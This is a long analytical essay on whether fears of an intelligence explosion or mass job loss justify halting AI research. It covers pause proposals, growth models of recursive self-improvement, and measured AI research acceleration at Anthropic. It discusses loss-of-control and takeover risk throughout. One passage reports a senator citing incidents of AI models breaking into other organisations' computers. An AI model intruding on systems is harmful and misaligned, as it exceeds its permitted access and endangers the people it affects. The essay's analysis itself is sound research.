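# Whether an Intelligence Explosion or Mass Job Loss Justifies Halting AI Research

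## What is being claimed, and what would count as a justification

Proposals to halt artificial intelligence (AI) research ask companies, governments or scientists to stop the work that makes AI systems more capable. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build many of the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. People who want a halt give many reasons, including propaganda and new weapons. Two concern speed. AI might improve itself faster than people can follow, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. It might also take over jobs faster than workers can move into other ones, which would cause technological unemployment.

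Sceptics of a halt claim that neither an intelligence explosion nor mass job loss justifies one. They can hold this view even if they believe that both events are coming and would be terrible, because they may think that a halt would fail to prevent them or that a less drastic measure would be enough.

### The two feared events

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that once machines were clever enough to improve their own design, each improvement would help them find the next, and they would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good called this the intelligence explosion, and that later authors called it the technological singularity. It is useful to distinguish the two terms. An intelligence explosion is a process that begins with recursive self-improvement,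 the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It counts as an explosion once progress keeps accelerating without added human effort. The singularity is a supposed result of that process, the point at which change driven by machine intelligence becomes too fast or too deep to predict. An explosion could hit a limit and stall before reaching that point.

Ordinary fast progress can be mistaken for an explosion. Suppose that a new generation of models doubles some measure of ability every six months, and that companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips to keep up that pace. This is exponential growth, and it might transform an economy, but people still drive it. Now suppose that the number of researchers stays fixed and each generation halves the time needed to develop the next: six months, then three, then six weeks. On paper, infinitely many generations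 would fit into one year. No physical process could follow that series for long, but even the first few steps would be alarming.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in an intelligence explosion expect it to happen. Once AI systems do most or all of the work of AI research, the abilities of human experts no longer limit its pace. Even a shortage of compute, the processing power used to train and run models, might ease if AI systems designed better chips. Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, however. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted at length in *The Pacing of the Frontier* by the blogger thezvi, says the industry is already in a weak form of it, since AI systems write part of the software. He expects full automation to be different in kind, with a gain in ability that recently took three to six months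 arriving at least every 24 hours. His forecast may well be wrong, but it shows the scale of change people mean by an explosion.

The fear about work can confuse displacement with technological unemployment. Workers are displaced when they lose tasks or jobs to machines, and they may find other work. Technological unemployment is the joblessness that results when displacement outpaces the creation of new work and the movement of workers into it. The number of people unemployed for this reason is roughly the number displaced each year multiplied by the average number of years each spends looking for work. If machines displace two million workers a year and each needs six months to find a job, about one million are out of work at any moment. If the search takes two years, the figure is four million, even though machines displace workers at the same rate. A halt can affect only the rate of displacement,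 whereas retraining and job creation affect how long the search takes.

People who hold one of the two fears often reject the other. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, written soon after a DeepMind program beat a world champion at the board game Go, put the chance of a singularity in the foreseeable future at "exceedingly small" but treated job loss as a real and substantive threat. To the standard reply that new jobs absorb displaced workers, as factories once absorbed farm labourers, the article answered that AI reaches many parts of the economy at once, which leaves fewer other jobs for those workers to move into. It recommended public planning and did not propose a halt. Its case against an explosion is now dated, since it rested partly on the observation that the learning systems of the day did not improve themselves, but the combination of views is still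 common. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into doctrines, one of which predicts that humanity will lose control of AI and probably die out or lose its power for good. Another predicts that AI will replace people in many tasks while the economy and civilisation carry on in recognisable form. People who hold the second doctrine generally expect slower progress. So evidence that AI is advancing slowly would weaken the case about control but might not weaken the case about jobs.

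### Stopping what, and for how long

A halt, in the strict sense, is an open-ended stop to research and training that make AI systems more capable, though existing systems may stay in use. A pause has an end date or a stated condition for resuming. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes pausing when dangerous capabilities are discovered in a model. Earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to tests in this way.

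A slowdown, or pacing, limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping the advance. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a working definition of pacing as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Calls for a slowdown can differ in what the new pace is meant to be slower than. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". He wants to avoid an acceleration that has not yet happened. Making progress slower than it is now would be a different policy, though it is also called a slowdown.

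It also matters whether a halt would stop research, training, release or use. Research covers experiments and new ideas, including work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Training is the computation that produces a model. Release makes the model available to customers, and use is what customers then do with it. One of these can be restricted without restricting the others. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both episodes restricted release and use but did not halt research.

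The simplest proposal from the AI Futures Project would require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. Customers would notice little change. The project acknowledges that companies could generate training data in advance and store it, and that human engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. This is a small case of overhang, the buildup of unused chips, data or ideas during a pause that allows faster progress when it ends. The project also suggests a milder option, a required delay of nine months between training a frontier model and using it to improve later models. Under any of these rules, diffusion, the spread of existing AI systems through firms and households, could continue, which matters a great deal for the argument from jobs.

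### Four premises

Any argument from a feared event to a halt needs four premises.

1. Likelihood: the event is likely enough to act on.
2. Severity: it would be bad enough to warrant what a halt costs.
3. Effectiveness: a halt would prevent the event or soften it.
4. Necessity: no less costly measure would do as well.

The first three fit into a rough inequality. Let *p* be the probability of the event if nobody halts anything, *H* the harm it would do, *r* the share of the expected harm that a halt would remove, and *C* the cost of the halt, including the benefits of AI that arrive late or never. Then a halt is worth having only if

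*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

If *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is one half, for example, the losses from the halt must be less than a twentieth of the harm. To be necessary, the halt must also have a larger net benefit than a slowdown, a waiting period, a tax or a retraining scheme.

The inequality shows why it matters which premise a sceptic denies. Likelihood and severity can make up for each other, so a supporter who concedes that an explosion is improbable can answer that extinction is bad enough to justify a halt even if *p* is small. But if *r* is zero, the inequality fails however likely or severe the harm is. A halt could even make *r* negative by handing the work to less careful people.

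The two kinds of sceptic also differ in whether they have reason to prepare and in what evidence could change their minds. Those who deny that the event is likely see little reason to prepare for it by any means, though a run of new evidence about AI could change their minds within months. Those who deny that a halt would work may be as frightened as its supporters, and so have every reason to look for another remedy in the meantime. More bad news about AI will not answer their objection, but news about treaties, inspections or the behaviour of rival states could.

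Thezvi lists three standard objections to a pause: that coordination is too hard, that the benefits of AI are too great to forgo, and that AI does not have enough potential to need a pause. The first is about whether a pause would work, the second about whether the harm is severe enough to justify losing those benefits, and the third about whether the harm is likely. Opponents of a pause sometimes raise all three together, although the second and third are hard to reconcile, because a technology with too little potential to be dangerous is unlikely to have benefits too great to postpone.

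A sceptic may deny one premise of the argument from an intelligence explosion and a different premise of the argument from job loss. But even if neither danger justifies a halt alone, the two together might. One halt would act on both dangers and its losses would be incurred only once, so two benefits that are each smaller than *C* could add up to more than *C*. A sceptic who rejects any halt also has to answer this combined case, perhaps by arguing that a measure with smaller losses would deal with one of the dangers.

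Some supporters of a halt would object to how the inequality is set up, because it seems to require them to prove the danger. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI with a bridge. If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 per cent chance of disaster or one above 90 per cent, he argues, the authorities would close it at once and settle the dispute later. The comparison is a fair reason to put the burden of proof on the builders for likelihood and severity, but it doesn't show that a halt would be effective. Closing a bridge works because one authority controls the road and nobody can quickly build another bridge beside it.

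A medical case can test the scheme. Suppose a company is researching a drug that appears to cause liver failure, and a regulator must decide whether to stop the research. Likelihood covers whether the drug causes the failures and how often, which could be one patient in fifty or one in a hundred thousand. Severity depends on the disease as well as the side effect, since patients with a fatal cancer may accept a risk that nobody would run for hay fever. As for effectiveness, stopping the trial protects the people who would have enrolled, but it does nothing for patients who already take the drug by prescription, and little if a rival is testing a near-identical compound abroad. Stopping may also be unnecessary if a lower dose would prevent the damage or a monthly blood test would catch it early, though finding a safer dose would take more research. The comparison fails on evidence, because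 trials produce a count of injured patients and nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion. Estimates of its likelihood therefore rest on trends and argument.

### Calls for restraint since 2000

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early and much discussed case for giving up some research. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) because he argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He expected computing power sufficient for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and he feared extinction. His remedy was "relinquishment", an effort to "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

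Joy's essay touches all four premises. He argues for the necessity of relinquishment by rejecting two alternatives, escape into space and defensive shields, which he thought as dangerous as the things they would keep out. For effectiveness he pointed to biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the 1972 convention. He admitted that verification would be hard, and harder the more the forbidden work resembled legitimate work. This admission weakens his example considerably, because the technologies he wanted to restrict had a large commercial market and biological weapons did not. Job loss enters the essay only as a route to extinction. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot industries bidding up the price of matter and energy until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec himself thought that governments could tax those industries and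 keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while, which would not require a halt.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted that the dangers were real, and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he rejected Joy's remedy. He argued that abandoning broad fields would drive them underground, where only "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have the expertise, and would deny treatment to millions of sick people. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. So Kurzweil conceded that the harm was likely but denied that broad relinquishment would be effective or necessary. His evidence was that defenders had contained computer viruses, which also self-replicate,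 at a cost he put at under a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing. He acknowledged that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but answered that people would respond far more intensely to something lethal. That assumes there is time to respond after the first bad case, which Joy doubted.

Nine years later, a panel of computer scientists disagreed with Kurzweil about how likely an intelligence explosion was. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, had convened the panel in 2008. It met at Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975 during a moratorium on that research. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about any large-scale loss of control. They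 also remarked that AI scientists found the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing. The panel wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The panel did not ask for a halt, and the interim report does not discuss job loss.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action", but that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception had begun to work. The panel may have judged the evidence of 2009 correctly, but its experience suggests that a case against a halt based on likelihood alone needs to be rechecked often.

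The first mass appeal for a pause came in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and, shortly after, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The proposed pause addressed only the second question. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing safety protocols, which might help with control, but firms would have remained free to put GPT-4 to work. The letter separately recommended well-resourced public institutions to cope with economic disruption.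 It also stated that the signatories did not want a pause on AI development in general.

The following year, the economist Avi Goldfarb went through the same list of worries in *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2024). He left open whether AI would raise productivity much and, if it did, whether it would increase or reduce inequality. The premises about the likelihood and severity of harm to workers therefore remained unsettled.

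In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another, much shorter text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The preamble again gives both reasons, listing concerns from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to possible extinction. Obsolescence is a stronger idea than unemployment because retraining cannot help people if no employer has any use for human work.

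The signatories disagreed about whether the text called for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. A supporter quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text states conditions for lifting the prohibition, so it describes a pause, which would cover superintelligence and no other AI research. But it does not specify who would decide that the conditions had been met. If scientists never reached a consensus, the pause would become permanent.

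Employees of the AI companies wrote the next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text with 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has also argued for a slowdown in his own name. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their reason was the possibility of an intelligence explosion, though they did not use that term, and they did not mention jobs. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

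It also contains no request to stop or slow anything yet. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development, which amounts to saying that the effectiveness premise is false today and that governments should work to make it true. Their views on slowing or stopping differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. A colleague who signs as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping", and Ball did not know whether a slower pace would ever be necessary.

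Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies have an interest in the matter, because a company looks better to investors if people believe it is about to automate research, and rules that bind the whole industry can protect the firms already in front. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that complaint and a blunter one, that the signatories could simply stop their own work. According to the letter, competition prevents any one company from slowing alone, which is a serious argument but also a convenient one for the companies.

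In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to pause AI development. He cited incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and the use of AI to create new viruses. In September the sponsors of three state laws on AI safety urged the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing, and wrote that coordinated pacing was likely the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). They were claiming that a slowdown is necessary, and anyone who accepts that claim still needs a further argument to justify a halt.

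## How likely an intelligence explosion is

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) quotes Good's short argument for an intelligence explosion before arguing against the idea. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

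The first steps of Good's argument are nearly true by definition, but they don't establish its conclusion. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, the second 1.5, the third 1.75, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 2. Each step might also take longer than the last. Good gave a reason to think improvement could continue without people, but no reason to think it would speed up.

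The philosopher David Chalmers filled part of the gap in 2010. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that surpasses that person by at least as much as that person surpasses a mouse. His argument has three premises.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
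3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, absent defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate effort at prevention. A successful halt would be a defeater, so his conclusion is about a world without a halt, which is also the world in which *p*, the probability of the feared event, has to be estimated. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and see no reason to act this decade.

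Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Chalmers argued for that growth using a proportionality thesis, according to which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design one 10 per cent better than itself, ability grows a thousandfold in 73 generations.

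Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was that Alan Turing, with only fairly slightly more design ability than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the first days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that it cannot show what happens over dozens of generations. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design a computer. Both objections seem right. The proportionality thesis may still be true, but testing it requires comparing how fast research ability grows with how fast research gets harder.

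### A model of software progress

Economists have a simple equation for this comparison. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. Let *R* be research effort. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*k*.

The left side is the rate at which software improves. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is zero, a constant research effort yields the same percentage improvement every year. If *b* is positive, the percentage shrinks as *A* rises. The exponent *k* measures the returns to effort. If *k* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. *k* is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. At *k* = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to double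 its pace.

As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire them and buy equipment for them. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of *A* doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so *R* grows in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1+*k*−*b*),

and dividing by *A* gives a percentage growth rate of *A*^(*k*−*b*). If *k* exceeds *b*, growth gets faster as software improves. If the two are equal, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If *b* exceeds *k*, AI systems go on improving themselves at a falling rate. Each doubling takes 2^−(*k*−*b*) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times for *k* − *b* = 0.2 and 1.15 times for *k* − *b* = −0.2. The table shows the length of each doubling in months if the first takes a year.

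| Doubling of *A* | *k* − *b* = 0.2 | *k* − *b* = 0 | *k* − *b* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 12 | 41.8 |
| All ten together | 69.5 | 120 | 242 |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take under six years in the left-hand column and about twenty in the right-hand one, although the two columns differ by only 0.4 in an exponent that nobody knows well. In the left-hand column, the infinite series of doubling times has a finite sum of 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the first doubling time, so on paper *A* becomes infinite after seven years and nine months.

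That cannot happen, so the equation must stop being true at some earlier point. Any given task requires some minimum amount of computation, which limits what better software can do with a fixed number of chips. Training runs and experiments also take time, so once the equation predicts a doubling every few weeks, a three-month training run will delay it. And *b* and *k* only summarise past experience over a limited range, so they may change. As a caution, Thorstad cites a 1960 model that projected past growth in world population forward and reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The practical effect depends on how many doublings happen before some limit takes hold. Three would make software eight times as efficient, which is a serious change but much smaller than the gap between a person and a mouse.

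### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad disputes the strong claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce this. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubles every two years. Most defenders therefore assume growth of the kind in the left-hand column above, sometimes much steeper. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims start out implausible and that their defenders have not produced the strong evidence they need. He is right about Bostrom's figures. But an intelligence explosion in the sense used here requires only that progress keeps accelerating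 without added human effort, and a few doublings of that kind would qualify.

Thorstad's main empirical objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won more than forty approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad points out that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from who works on it.

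This evidence shows that *b* is greater than zero, and defenders of an explosion agree. They need only *k* to be greater than *b*, and the history of chips is more favourable to them than it looks. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so the industry had to raise its research effort about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, to keep up that pace. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of output. In the equation, when progress is steady and effort is rising, this ratio equals *k*/*b*, so *k* was about five times *b*. If chips had been able to do the research that improves chips, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. They could not, and the ratio for AI software may be much lower. But even a steep fall in research productivity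 doesn't show whether an explosion is likely unless it is compared with the growth in output.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million times in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Part of this depends on the choice of scale, because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The rest of the objection has some force. Defenders can answer that twice as many AI researchers of the same ability still provide twice the labour, but more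 of them may not solve a problem that needs a cleverer researcher. Suppose that effective research effort grows only as *A*^0.6. If *k* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the condition for acceleration fails, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is less than 0.4. If effort grew in proportion to *A*, the same *k* and *b* would produce an explosion.

Physical limits matter less for the model, at least at first. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that circuits overheat, and that new chip plants cost billions. These are good reasons to doubt an explosion that depends on ever better hardware. A software explosion on existing chips would reach such limits only when the software had little room left to improve.

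### Too few chips for the experiments

The equation treats research effort as one quantity, but AI research uses at least two: researchers' labour and the compute on which they run experiments. AI systems could multiply the labour while the number of chips stays the same. Thorstad, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, uses an algorithm to illustrate how this could limit progress. If nine-tenths of its component processes can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster, however fast those nine-tenths become. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

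The damage from the shortage depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Suppose both start at 1 and compute stays there. If they substitute poorly, so that research effort is their harmonic mean, 2/(1/labour + 1/compute), ten times the labour raises effort to 1.82 and a thousand times raises it to just under 2, but it never reaches 2. Near that ceiling, effort can't grow enough to offset the increasing difficulty of ideas, so each doubling of *A* takes longer than the last, whatever the value of *k*. If they substitute better, so that effort is the square root of labour times compute, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the effort, and there is no ceiling. An explosion is then possible, but only if half of *k* exceeds *b*.

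Supporters of the explosion hypothesis reply that better software also reduces the computation experiments need. If a new training method needs half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. This reply works as long as small experiments are informative about large models. Some ideas succeed in small models and fail in large ones, and if the frontier keeps moving to larger models, the most important experiments will need more computation even as the others need less. The dispute is about how AI laboratories work, and they hold most of the relevant records.

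### What Anthropic has measured

Some of those records became public in June 2026 with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

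Such polls are hard to trust because people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 trial by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had raised it by 19 per cent. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is now only of historical interest, but the programmers' error is still a reason to be wary of self-reports. When METR (2026) tried to update the experiment, some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and others found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR judged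 the resulting central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect.

Anthropic's tests of research skill do not rely on self-reports, though the company designed and ran them. In one, it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these multiples as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. In another project, groups of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent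 in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

These results mostly concern carrying out research that someone else has defined. The evidence about judgement is more limited. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive path, and asked Claude models for a next step. A separate Claude judged the suggestions, knowing how each session had turned out. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent in November 2025. Selecting moments when people had chosen badly favoured the models. At 127 moments where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

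Anthropic argues that this gap may not matter much. Most progress in AI is incremental, so if people spend their time setting directions, which is a few per cent of the work, and Claude does the rest, there is still "compounding acceleration". This claim is too strong, because Amdahl's law limits the speedup. If people keep 5 per cent of the work and do it no faster than before, the whole process can become at most twenty times as fast, and then it stops accelerating. That would be an enormous change, but an explosion requires the human share to keep shrinking. Anthropic has already run into one such limit, since its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

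### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside body, then tried to measure the effect on the whole company. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

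METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, and that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Infobae reports that METR also worries that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which progress may be unusually quick, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

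Progress can also accelerate without AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models came from a new method of training and use, and a single invention of this kind can speed up progress for a while even if AI does not speed up research. METR's baseline period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival alone does not explain the later rise, though further gains from the same method might explain some of it.

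Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. METR takes no payment from AI companies, according to NDTV, though it accepts free access to their models. The result seems to have surprised METR's own staff, which counts in its favour. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating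 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Why the figures differ

These numbers, all for the same company in the same year, are eight times, four times, twice and "not yet by a factor of 2", but most of them measure different things.

In METR's informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in October reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they would not conflict with a doubling for the company as a whole. If AI makes half of the work in a research programme 12 times faster and leaves the other half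 unchanged, the programme speeds up by a factor of 1.85. The unchanged half might consist of waiting for training runs, reviewing code and deciding what to try.

Anthropic's public and private estimates are closer together. Its August risk report said that AI had increased research speed by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's complaint about candour is fair, but the public and private figures are consistent.

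The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Thezvi notes that the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

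Total acceleration also differs from acceleration caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase of 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. So Anthropic's progress could have roughly doubled without AI alone having doubled it. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches an early-warning threshold to automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the company seemed to have crossed the policy's line for "dramatic acceleration". Because the estimates are so close to two, whether a company has crossed such a line can depend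 on what it counts as acceleration and how it rounds the result.

### From faster progress to an explosion

METR's figure shows that AI now contributes substantially to AI research, which is a weak form of recursive self-improvement, but it does not show that *k* exceeds *b*. Suppose that *k* is 0.5 and that AI assistance quadruples effective research effort over a year. Progress then doubles in speed, whatever the value of *b*. After that, if *b* is large, progress slows again as ideas get harder to find, unless the company keeps adding staff and chips. If *b* is small, the better models raise research effort further and progress keeps accelerating. One doubling after one year is consistent with both cases, particularly as Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, even if no faster than before. Distinguishing between them would require several successive measurements, corrected for added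 staff and compute.

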